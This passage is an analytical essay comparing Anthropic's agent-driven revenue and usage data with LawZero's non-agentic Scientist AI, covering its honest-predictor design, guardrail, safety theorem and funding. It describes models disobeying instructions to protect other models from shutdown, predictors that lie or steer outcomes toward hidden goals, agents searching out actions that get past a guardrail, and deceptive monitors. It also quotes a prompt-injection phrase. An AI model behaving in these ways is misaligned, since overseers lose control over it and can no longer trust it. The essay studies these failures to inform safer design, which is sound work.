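| Second quarter of 2026 | $11,555 million | +$974 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16,956 million | −$567 million |

Anthropic took in more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but according to Financial Express, $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge. Anthropic had financed itself partly with notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the shares rose in value.

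Anthropic's revenue was $376 million in the quarter when Claude Code came out and about 30 times that in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Anthropic partly credits Claude Code and Cowork, along with rising demand for its models and wider adoption by businesses, as ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* reports. The timing is consistent with agents driving the growth, but the models also improved over the same period, so timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

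Few published figures cover agents alone. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) splits Anthropic's 2025 revenue by payment method, with about $3.8 billion from usage-based payments and $789 million from subscriptions. Customers in either group could have been using agents, chat or both.

Claude Code made up about 18% of Anthropic's run rate in February 2026, by a rough estimate. A run rate scales up recent revenue to a full year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown* puts Claude Code's run rate above $2.5 billion that month, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the whole company's at $14 billion. The share seems to have been rising quickly. *Meet the father of Claude*, from the investment site inter.capital, gives a Claude Code figure of $1 billion for November 2025,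 which would be about 11% of the company's $9 billion total at the end of that year.

The share for all agents must have been higher than 18%, because other companies build coding agents on Anthropic's models and pay for that use separately. It is unclear how much higher, since the same kind of payment also covers uses such as summarising documents or sorting emails. The estimate is also old given how fast Anthropic is growing. Its total run rate passed $65 billion in July.

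Later reports describe programming as a major use of AI but don't give separate figures for agents. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* attributes much of Anthropic's revenue to coding but gives no percentage. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, estimates that businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026 and that two companies took 70% of it. If those figures are right, the two companies sold about $24 billion of AI coding. The $34 billion may include tools that only suggest code, so it is at best an upper limit on what businesses spent on coding agents.

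Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and its other products is nearing saturation. Hindustan Times attributes the slowdown to large customers such as Meta and Microsoft pushing their staff towards in-house alternatives, companies limiting what engineers could spend, and a tenfold rise in daily use of OpenAI's Codex from early August. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' and expects growth to recover. Customers who switch from Claude Code to Codex are still using agents, so only the spending limits are even weak evidence against agents in general. The limits suggest that some companies had been paying for more agent work than they thought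 worthwhile.

Investors have committed sums that make sense only if demand keeps growing. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is more than 25 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Tom's Hardware counted about $725 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Most of what these companies are building can run a chatbot or a protein model as readily as an agent, so the totals give little evidence of which design investors favour. They do indicate the scale of the companies that non-agentic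 projects compete with for staff and computing power.

### Why company revenue cannot show that agents beat tools

Comparing Anthropic's $17 billion quarter with the budget of a small non-agentic project does not confirm the old prediction, for several reasons. The most important is how these companies charge.

Anthropic expects payment by use to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports. Customers pay largely by the token, and agents get through far more tokens than chatbots do. Suppose a chat question makes the model read 5,000 tokens. An agent starts a 40-step task with the same 5,000 tokens, adds 1,000 to its record at each step and rereads the whole record before every action. Over the task it reads

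40 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 980,000 tokens

or 196 times as many as the question required. If customers asked 100 questions for every task they delegated, the one task would still bring in about two-thirds of the revenue at a flat price per token. (The example leaves out the tokens the model writes.)

Providers usually discount text that the model has just read. If repeated text costs a tenth of the full price, the task costs about 28 times as much as the question and brings in about 22% of the revenue. The discount cuts the agent's share of revenue by two-thirds, even though customers behave the same way. Greater efficiency can also reduce agent revenue. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% from its predecessor's, so the same amount of agent work would now bring in less money.

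Customers chose to pay those bills, which is evidence that they find some tasks worth delegating to agents at the current price. But the prediction was that people would prefer agents to tools for the same work. Revenue figures aren't enough to test that while companies sell chatbots and agents together, and part of every agent sale pays for the predictive model that Barak compared to a forklift.

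Financial Express reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those five switched suppliers, its revenue could change considerably, whatever thousands of smaller customers preferred.

### What people and firms do with AI

Usage counts avoid the problem of pricing, and they favour tools much more. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), written with academic co-authors, is the largest such study. It used automated classifiers to sort a sample of messages from personal accounts by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking" (requests for information or advice), 40% were "doing" (requests for a finished piece of work, such as an email or some code), and the remaining 11% expressed something without requesting either. Asking had grown faster than doing over the previous year. Programming made up only about 4%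 of messages.

The 40% of messages labeled "doing" does not measure agent use, because a person who has ChatGPT draft an email and then sends it is still using a tool. Nearly everything in the study was tool use. Among work-related messages, 56% were "doing", and most of those "doing" messages were requests for writing.

The study left out business accounts and programmers who reach the models through other software, and agents were most common among these users. Its data end in the summer of 2025, around the launch of ChatGPT Agent and before Cowork existed, so they cover a period before most people had a general-purpose agent to use.

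Anthropic's prospectus has newer evidence on office workers. Rijo reports that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person on its enterprise plan who doesn't write code. Because agents use tokens quickly, this suggests that most of these people delegate little and mainly ask questions or request drafts. This isn't conclusive, since the average could include a small group of heavy users, and some agent tasks may cost little. By contrast, companies are rationing what their engineers spend on AI.

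Surveys of firms show adoption of agents running ahead of results. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was unchanged at 37%. That share should eventually rise if agents are a clear improvement on the tools they replaced, but it may be too early to tell, since a company that started using agents widely in the spring would hardly see them in its annual profit by August. The survey question also covers only whether AI had any effect, so a firm whose gain doubled would count the same as before. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that firms adopted agents because the gains were already clear.

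Research on programmers offers a partial explanation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so there was no clear increase in software that people wanted.

Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue for removing people from the process, can explain the gap between the first two numbers. Suppose writing code is a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes only that part 2.8 times as fast. Releases then speed up by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8), which equals 1.3 when *s* is about 36%. On these assumptions, the rest of the time goes to deciding what to build, reviewing and testing it, and coordinating the work.

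Gwern would expect companies to hand those remaining parts to agents too, and Anthropic's use of Claude to review code and run experiments is a step in that direction. Whether this helps depends on how much of the remaining work is delay that a machine can remove and how much is judgement about what is worth making. The flat downloads suggest that judgement matters more, because releasing software faster doesn't give anyone a new reason to install it.

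## How is Scientist AI meant to work without being an agent?

Coding agents get much of their skill from outcome-based reinforcement learning, and LawZero wants Scientist AI to match their intelligence without that training. The plan relies on the difference between predicting an action's effects and choosing an action for its effects. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, Bengio compared the system to a good climate model, whose forecasts stay the same however foolishly people might react to them.

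In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divided Scientist AI into a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. They meant it to serve as a guardrail and a scientific tool, and to help researchers build more powerful AI safely. The proposal contained no equations. They supplied the mathematics in the 2026 paper, which describes a single predictor, a component that suggests explanations, and ordinary code that controls what the system outputs.

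LawZero objects both to reinforcement learning and to how current models learn from text. Bengio pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other models from being shut down. Rewards don't obviously explain this, because it is unclear what a model gains by saving another. But people protect others like themselves, and a model could have picked up the habit from human writing. If so, the training text needs different treatment even when a model is trained without reinforcement learning.

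### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model learns to continue a sentence whether or not the sentence is true. LawZero would first convert each item of training text into one of two kinds of record, a process called contextualisation. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, along with the source's name, the place of publication and the date. Most text becomes a communication act, the default for anything that isn't clearly a factual observation.

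Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The claim is false, but the predictor trains only on the fact that the society made it, which is true. Treating text this way might also offer some protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text that an AI reads. The predictor would receive the words "ignore previous instructions" as something a web page contained, not as an order.

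How much a repeated claim counts as evidence depends on where it came from. Suppose that, before anyone reads about it, a herbal supplement has a 10% chance of curing colds, and that a website is twice as likely to recommend it if it works as if it doesn't. One recommendation raises the probability to about 18%, and ten independent ones raise it to about 99%. But if all ten sites copied the same press release, the probability stays at about 18%, because together they are no more evidence than one. A model that imitates its sources would tend to repeat the claim more often with every copy. Scientist AI would have to find the best explanation for all ten pages, including the possibility that the manufacturer paid for them.

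That explanation needs statements about the world as well as statements about speakers. The predictor therefore also uses the factual form for hypotheses that may be false, such as "the supplement cures colds". Statisticians call unobserved quantities like this latent variables. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed *x*, the predictor must be trained to include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations and give it a probability. Users can later ask whether *x* is true, whereas an ordinary language model can only predict what a person would be likely to say about *x*.

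Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts are there mainly to teach the predictor what a statement about the world looks like. Mathematical proofs and program outputs provide plenty of these facts, and engineers can approve whole databases without checking each entry. Theorems contain no information about human psychology, but the predictor has to apply the form it learns from them to statements about psychology.

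Whether it could do so is uncertain. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he could imagine it working well or failing completely. Bengio expected any failure to show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from both zero and one. But the predictor might fail in a worse way, by learning to treat "*x* is true" as "most experts would say *x*" in a field without verified facts. The two interpretations fit the training text almost equally well when experts are usually right. They differ when most experts are wrong, which is when an independent answer would be most useful.

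Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact helps to explain many things at once, such as measurements, translations and contradictory reports. They argue that training would penalise a distorted meaning because it would make these explanations longer and less consistent, but they present this as an assumption to test. Contextualisation is the first step of the design, and the meaning of every later answer depends on it, but they specify it only as a set of requirements, without a finished algorithm.

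### The predictor and the explainer

The predictor takes two statements and returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given that *x* is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from combining prior expectations with data. For any theory about the world, Bayes' rule says that

P(theory | data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data | theory)

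A theory's posterior probability is found by multiplying its prior, which in this design favours theories with short descriptions, by a measure of how well the theory explains the records, and then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the theories sum to one. To answer a question, an ideal Bayesian reasoner would average the predictions of all the theories, weighting each by the theory's posterior probability.

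Once the prior and the data are fixed, each question has one correct posterior probability. LawZero's training objective is a penalty that equals zero only if the predictor gives that probability for every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on evidence and not on what the answers would achieve. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers.

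There are far too many possible theories for anyone to calculate the full posterior, so a real predictor could only approximate it. The most worrying errors are confident ones. The paper counts an answer as a failure of caution if, for example, the predictor gives a statement more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. It proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all the questions people ask, and the conclusion follows from that assumption in a few lines. The 2025 proposal relies on the same assumption when it claims that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, whereas it tends to make agents more dangerous.

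The predictor can answer immediately or with help from the explainer, a second trained model that suggests statements relevant to the question. Suppose someone asks whether a new pill lowers blood pressure, and the explainer suggests "the drug survives digestion." The predictor gives this statement a 70% chance of being true. It gives the pill a 60% chance of working if the drug survives and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the pill works is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 43%. In practice the system would average over several sets of suggestions.

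A person can see that this answer depends heavily on digestion and can challenge the 70%. Ordinary reasoning models also write out their steps, but those steps may not be what produced the answer. In Scientist AI, the probability of each step enters the calculation, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another. The network could still contain information that never appears in the statements it suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

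### What training may not reward

The main safety rule, called consequence invariance, is that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. The rule excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on raters. It also excludes rewarding a published forecast for coming true, and choosing between saved versions of a model by how well they performed after release.

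The predictor may forecast consequences, as long as it learns from data collected beforehand. If LawZero later observes what an answer led to, it can add that observation to the data for a future model. The rule also allows some uses of a score. For example, a component that chooses database searches could learn from whether each search made the predictor's answers more accurate, because that score doesn't depend on any effect on the world.

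Older proposals for oracles often lacked this rule. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers expected an oracle to need rewards for good predictions, which would give it reasons to lie. A false answer today might persuade people to provide more computing power, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Training on past data removes that incentive, which convincingly answers the older worry.

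A company would find it hard to keep LawZero's rule against selecting a model for its consequences. Software firms routinely test two versions of a product on their users and keep the more popular one, which is this kind of selection. YouTube's large gain from reinforcement learning, one of Gwern's main examples, also came from the kind of feedback that LawZero forbids.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. They swap labels throughout between possible futures that are equally probable given the past, and call training consequence-invariant if it treats the relabelled predictors exactly as it treated the originals. A process that favoured one of those futures would fail, because the swap would change which predictors it favoured.

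They illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor publishes, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast inside the limits is therefore accurate, so a predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number without making an error. To bring it to 10, the predictor would publish 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

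A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because left and right are interchangeable at the start. If it favours steps to the right at 5, it must favour steps to the left equally strongly at −5, which takes the number away from 10. It could still steer towards zero by favouring left at 5 and right at −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that they have not fully worked out how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule about rewards.

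### The guardrail

The predictor never releases anything itself. A scaffold passes it questions and controls which answers get out, and it uses the same predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold obtains the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and the probability of the same harm if it stays silent. It then compares the two using log-odds, defined as logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

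excess log-odds = logit(probability of harm with the answer) − logit(probability of harm without it)

If the excess reaches a threshold chosen by the designers, the scaffold withholds the answer.

Suppose harm has a probability of 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −4.6, so the excess is about 2.3, and a threshold of 2 blocks the answer. In terms of ordinary odds, a threshold of 2 blocks any answer that would multiply the odds of harm by 7.4 or more. The rule gives quite different results depending on how likely the harm was to begin with:

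| Chance of harm without the answer | Chance with the answer | Excess log-odds | Result at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Withheld |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6 | Released |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 2.3 | Withheld |
| 50% | 85% | 1.7 | Released |

The rule blocks the third case, which adds less than one chance in 10,000 of harm, but allows the fourth, which adds 35 percentage points. A relative measure makes sense for catastrophes that are normally very unlikely, but it works poorly when harm is already probable. In the interview, Bengio described a simpler guardrail that sets a limit on the probability of harm itself, which would treat the fourth case more sensibly.

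Small increases can also add up. If five answers in a row each raise the log-odds by 1, all of them pass, but together they raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk from a series of answers. They don't prove that the rule for single answers keeps the total below this limit, but they suggest one possible solution, a risk budget that each released answer would draw on. The guardrail also relies on silence being the cautious choice, which is reasonable for a question about explosives but not for one about a suspected heart attack.

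The scaffold also has to deal with forecasts that influence their own outcome. Suppose publishing a 5% chance that a bank will fail keeps its customers calm and the chance at 5%, while publishing a 90% chance starts a run that raises it to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggested making predictions for an imaginary world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This avoids self-fulfilling forecasts, but the answer may be wrong in the real world, where people read it. The 2026 design instead works out the effect of publishing each possible answer, and if several are accurate, the scaffold selects one by a written rule, such as the least expected harm. Whoever writes that rule helps to decide whether the bank survives, so some agency remains, but it is in code that people can inspect.

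Bengio sees a use for this guardrail because he considers both current ways of monitoring agents inadequate. A small, simple monitor may miss what a more intelligent agent is doing, and a large language model may be as deceptive as the agent it watches. An honest predictor would avoid the problem of deception, but it could still miss what the agent is doing if it were much less capable.

### The safety theorem

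Because the predictor serves as its own guardrail, a bad predictor could approve its own harmful answers. The theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail running, it would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. Such harms include an AI system escaping human oversight or accumulating resources for itself.

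The theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training penalty, so that each band contains predictors of roughly equal accuracy. In any band, some fraction of the predictors that random initial settings could produce would be dangerous. Call the largest such fraction *R*. Training might increase the dangerous fraction within a band, and *C* is the largest factor by which it does so. Then at every point in training,

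probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If *C* were a billion, that limit would rise to one in a thousand. The proof applies these two definitions to each band and adds up the results, so how low the limit is depends on how small *C* and *R* are. The paper gives reasons to expect both to be small, but nobody can calculate either directly.

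The argument is that *R* should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, each over 100 turns that the guardrail should have blocked. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the mistakes as independent. One blind spot, such as treating emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors had that blind spot, *R* would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the dangerous fraction could be much larger if harmful errors happen to lie where predictors can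 vary widely with little effect on their training penalty.

The theorem also assumes more than the intuition behind it supports. Bengio asked in the interview what evil could come from a randomly initialised neural network, and answered, "Not much". That is true of typical random networks, which can do almost nothing. But the theorem requires it to be true of the extremely rare random settings that would already predict as well as a fully trained system, and experience with ordinary random networks is very little evidence about those.

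The case for a small *C* is stronger. Consequence invariance means that no reward leads training towards harmful results, so any increase in the dangerous fraction would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something that training favours. For example, goal-directed planning inside the network might help it predict people who plan. The paper argues that a hidden planner would either show up in the explanations or make errors that training penalises. But the penalty might be weak. If safety questions made up 1% of training and the predictor misjudged one in 1,000 of them, only 0.001% of training would involve the error.

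The theorem also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result, and that an ideal Bayesian predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe enough. It measures harm by the posterior instead of by what happens, so a danger that the data don't reveal doesn't count. The paper excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, and groups of predictors that interact. A wrong answer would harm a hospital in the same way whether it came from dishonesty or an honest mistake, but the theorem addresses only dishonesty.

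LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, notes most of these limits. It also claims no trade-off between accuracy and safety. According to the paper, the same training encourages both. In use, however, the guardrail achieves safety by refusing to answer, and a stricter threshold means more refusals, so customers could still face a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

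The theorem is more a research programme than a guarantee. Researchers can train many predictors and look for dangerous ones with similar penalties. Finding many would disprove the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

### Can a predictor compete without acting?

Bengio and colleagues argue that only the predictor needs to be non-agentic. The scaffold, or a person, can search databases, run simulations and carry out experiments, then give the results to the predictor as new evidence. This is their response to the worry that a system without agency would lose to its rivals because it could not experiment, gather information or adapt.

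A good predictor can calculate which experiment would teach the most before anyone runs it, which answers part of Gwern's argument about learning. Suppose two theories are equally probable and two experiments could test them. In the first experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. The first experiment is expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information and the second about 0.03, where one bit would settle the question. The calculation requires only predictions, and a scientist can then decide whether to run the first experiment.

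It is less clear how the predictor would learn practical skills. Wiblin pointed out that language models with wide knowledge had long struggled to use a web page and needed much extra training to do it. Bengio replied that Scientist AI could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. But someone has to produce those records, and random attempts can contain too few successes to learn from, as with Gwern's robot arm. For some skills, LawZero might therefore depend on data from the reward-trained agents it considers dangerous. The paper also states that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would put it outside the safety argument, so Scientist AI gives up the method that made AlphaGo superhuman.

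Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expected Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and computing power. His main reason was that it would learn the causes behind its data. The laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change, so a model that has learned causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. His interviewer, Wiblin, doubted this, since AI companies would presumably have invested more in the approach if it offered such an advantage. Bengio replied that the companies were focused on short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. Both explanations are plausible, but only a comparison of trained models could show whether Scientist AI is more capable.

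### From guardrail to agent

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues wrote that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it repeated questions. They treated this mainly as misuse, which could lead to a loss of human control without proper safeguards. By 2026, LawZero was planning a similar conversion itself, with safeguards built in.

The guardrail is already a small step towards agency. Bengio described it in the interview as "a kind of agentic thing", because it makes a choice with the goal of avoiding dangerous actions. The next step is to ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal without violating a safety goal, and then to act on the answer. A system that repeats this procedure over many steps is an agent. Suppose a user wants more space on a server. Deleting old files has a 99% chance of success and a 4% chance of serious harm, while moving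 them to an archive has an 85% chance of success and a 0.2% chance of harm. With a 1% limit on harm, the system would archive the files.

An agent that searches widely for successful actions also makes the guardrail much more likely to fail, because it tends to find actions that the guardrail wrongly considers safe. If the guardrail passes one harmful action in 10,000, a search through 50,000 harmful but effective actions has a 99% chance of finding at least one that gets through. Bengio accepts that no guardrail can withstand an agent trained to defeat it. He proposes using the same network as both agent and guardrail and training the two together, so that the agent avoids actions whose risk the guardrail cannot estimate reliably. He says this can preserve the safety guarantees of the original predictor.

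Bengio and colleagues did not prove this in the 2026 paper, which came out after the interview, and left the safety of agents built on the predictor to later work. LawZero likewise describes agentic extensions as current research. Extending the published argument to agents is difficult because it depends on harmful outcomes being almost impossible to reach by accident. An agent deliberately searches for actions that produce particular outcomes, so a new proof would have to show that this search doesn't make harmful outcomes easier to reach.

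Cost may also lead LawZero to build a system that its guarantees don't cover. The theorem requires training from scratch, and Bengio thinks a full agent would need about as much computing power as the most advanced models. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper, but the theorem would no longer apply because the network would already have learned by imitation. Bengio still thinks the cheaper version is worth building, and hopes experiments will show it to be more honest.

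Scientist AI counts as a non-agentic project as long as LawZero offers it as a predictor that answers questions or a guardrail that checks other systems. The later system LawZero plans to build would be an agent, no matter how honest the predictor inside it was. Building it would be an attempt to train agents more safely rather than to provide an alternative to them.

The change supports the prediction that tools tend to acquire agency. Bengio said that he had put too much emphasis on non-agentic predictors when presenting the idea, and that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". Customers had not abandoned Scientist AI for an agent, so this is evidence only of expected demand for agents. It is still significant because LawZero set out to offer an alternative to agents, then began planning its own agent before showing whether the alternative could compete.

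## What has LawZero obtained, and what has it delivered?

LawZero launched with about US$30 million in donations, and within fifteen months Canada and Germany had promised it up to C$300 million. Its backers have so far funded a research idea, and LawZero has not yet shown a working version of Scientist AI in public. The funding is therefore good evidence that some people want an alternative to agents, but much weaker evidence that the alternative can compete.

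### From donors to governments

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 after developing it at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. McIntyre (2025) reported in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents* that LawZero had US$30 million from funders including Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to reports at the time, the money would last about 18 months, which implies spending of roughly US$20 million a year.

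That August the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) said the grant brought its total above US$35 million and would support a system that could also help with scientific research and drug discovery. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant. The new total is about US$5 million higher than the earlier one, though other donations may have arrived in between. At US$20 million a year, US$35 million would run out around March 2027, and sooner if LawZero kept hiring. It therefore needed a much larger backer during 2026.

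Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI in February 2026 that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). A few days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told an audience in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) also reported, in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, that LawZero was starting a campaign to raise enough money for more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much it wanted.

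In June the Canadian government highlighted LawZero and the language-model company Cohere in its national AI strategy, according to Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy*. In July the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources. LawZero (2026) did not give their size or value, so they cannot be added to the cash total.

The joint commitment followed on 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN conference in Montréal. LawZero (2026) said it would use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. It listed its other supporters as the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, NVIDIA, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to found some years after his essay on tools.

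None of these supporters is known to be paying to use Scientist AI. An agent company's revenue comes from customers who can leave if the product disappoints them, whereas LawZero's funding depends on whether foundations and ministers still believe in the research. This protects LawZero from market pressure for a while, but it also means LawZero could survive for years without showing that anyone prefers a predictor to an agent.

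### How firm is the C$300 million?

The words "up to" in the announcement mean that the sum is a maximum, not a guarantee, but some coverage left them out. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, for example, reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million.

The published shares don't quite match the total either. A report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, gives C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, and converts the German share to more than C$160 million. Together the shares come to more than C$310 million. A cautious exchange rate could explain the difference, because at C$1.50 to the euro the German share would be exactly C$150 million. If Germany has promised a fixed sum in euros, every change of ten Canadian cents per euro changes the total by C$10 million.

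LawZero's announcement gives only the total, and neither it nor TVN24's report mentions the conditions or a payment schedule, so it is unclear how much of the money LawZero has received. The conditions could matter more than the exact total. If the governments pay in stages and require results before each payment, LawZero may have to favour work it can finish quickly. If they have only agreed to a maximum, a later budget could reduce the amount.

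The ministers' statements suggest that they have aims besides safety. Solomon spoke of strengthening Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned jobs and competitive industries. A Canadian company that built agents could have satisfied much of this. Only Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, directly contrasted the design with agents, calling it an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents".

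LawZero's reliance on the two governments is also in tension with its reason for becoming a non-profit. According to BetaKit, it chose that structure "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures". At about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the US$35 million it had raised by August 2025 is worth about C$49 million. If the full C$300 million arrives, the two governments will have supplied about 86% of the combined sum. LawZero's independent board, chaired by Nike Foundation founder Maria Eitel, should help it resist interference in its research, but couldn't easily replace the money if a government stopped paying.

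### LawZero's budget beside Anthropic's

At the same exchange rate, the whole C$300 million commitment to LawZero is about US$216 million. Anthropic's operating costs for 2025 were about $12.6 billion, or 59 times as much. This figure comes from adding its operating loss to its revenue ($4,585 million + $8,060 million), using the accounts it published before selling shares.

That ratio makes LawZero look better funded relative to Anthropic than it is, because it compares one year of Anthropic's spending with money that LawZero will presumably spend over several. Anthropic's costs have also risen sharply since, to about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $126 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic would spend LawZero's entire commitment in less than two days. The table's 2026 figure of $46 billion is a full-year estimate based on the average monthly cost in the first nine months.

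| If LawZero spends the commitment over | LawZero's yearly spending | Anthropic's 2025 costs, as a multiple | Anthropic's 2026 costs, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | US$216 million | 59 | 213 |
| Three years | US$72 million | 176 | 639 |
| Five years | US$43 million | 293 | 1,065 |

Much of Anthropic's spending goes on running its models for customers, which LawZero doesn't have to do. Comparing research budgets alone would be fairer, but that can't be done from the operating accounts. Even if only a third of Anthropic's 2025 costs had gone on research, that would be about $4.2 billion, nearly 20 times everything the two governments have promised.

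By the standards of Canadian public funding, though, the sum is large. The Government of Canada (2025) agreed to invest up to C$240 million in Cohere, as part of a C$725 million project to expand Canadian computing capacity. Canada's reported contribution to LawZero is more than 60% of its investment in Cohere, even though LawZero has no product to sell. Cohere had other money to cover the remaining two-thirds of its project, while LawZero will have to pay for both staff and computers with what it gets from donors and governments.

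Staff and computing have to be funded from the same C$300 million. Suppose each employee costs C$250,000 a year, including overheads, and the money has to last four years. A staff of 200 would then cost C$200 million, leaving C$25 million a year for computing. That is about US$18 million, enough to rent roughly 1,000 advanced chips all year at US$2 an hour each. A staff of 300 would use up the whole C$300 million.

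LawZero's real costs may be quite different, and NVIDIA's donation reduces the need to rent. But 1,000 chips, while enough for many experiments, is very few for training a model to rival Anthropic's, since the largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands. On this budget LawZero can afford to test whether its method works on models of modest size. It would need another, much larger round of funding to repeat the work at the frontier.

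### Staff, papers and experiments

LawZero is still small, with roughly 40 staff according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, an article on the Canadian news site The Logic. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told The Logic that he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 in the years after that.

Most of what LawZero has published about Scientist AI is theory. Bengio and colleagues proposed the idea in 2025, shortly before the launch, and followed it with a non-technical overview and the mathematical paper on honest predictors. The work is substantial, and the mathematics makes the proposal much easier to criticise. But a proof about an ideal training process can't establish that the real process will produce a useful system.

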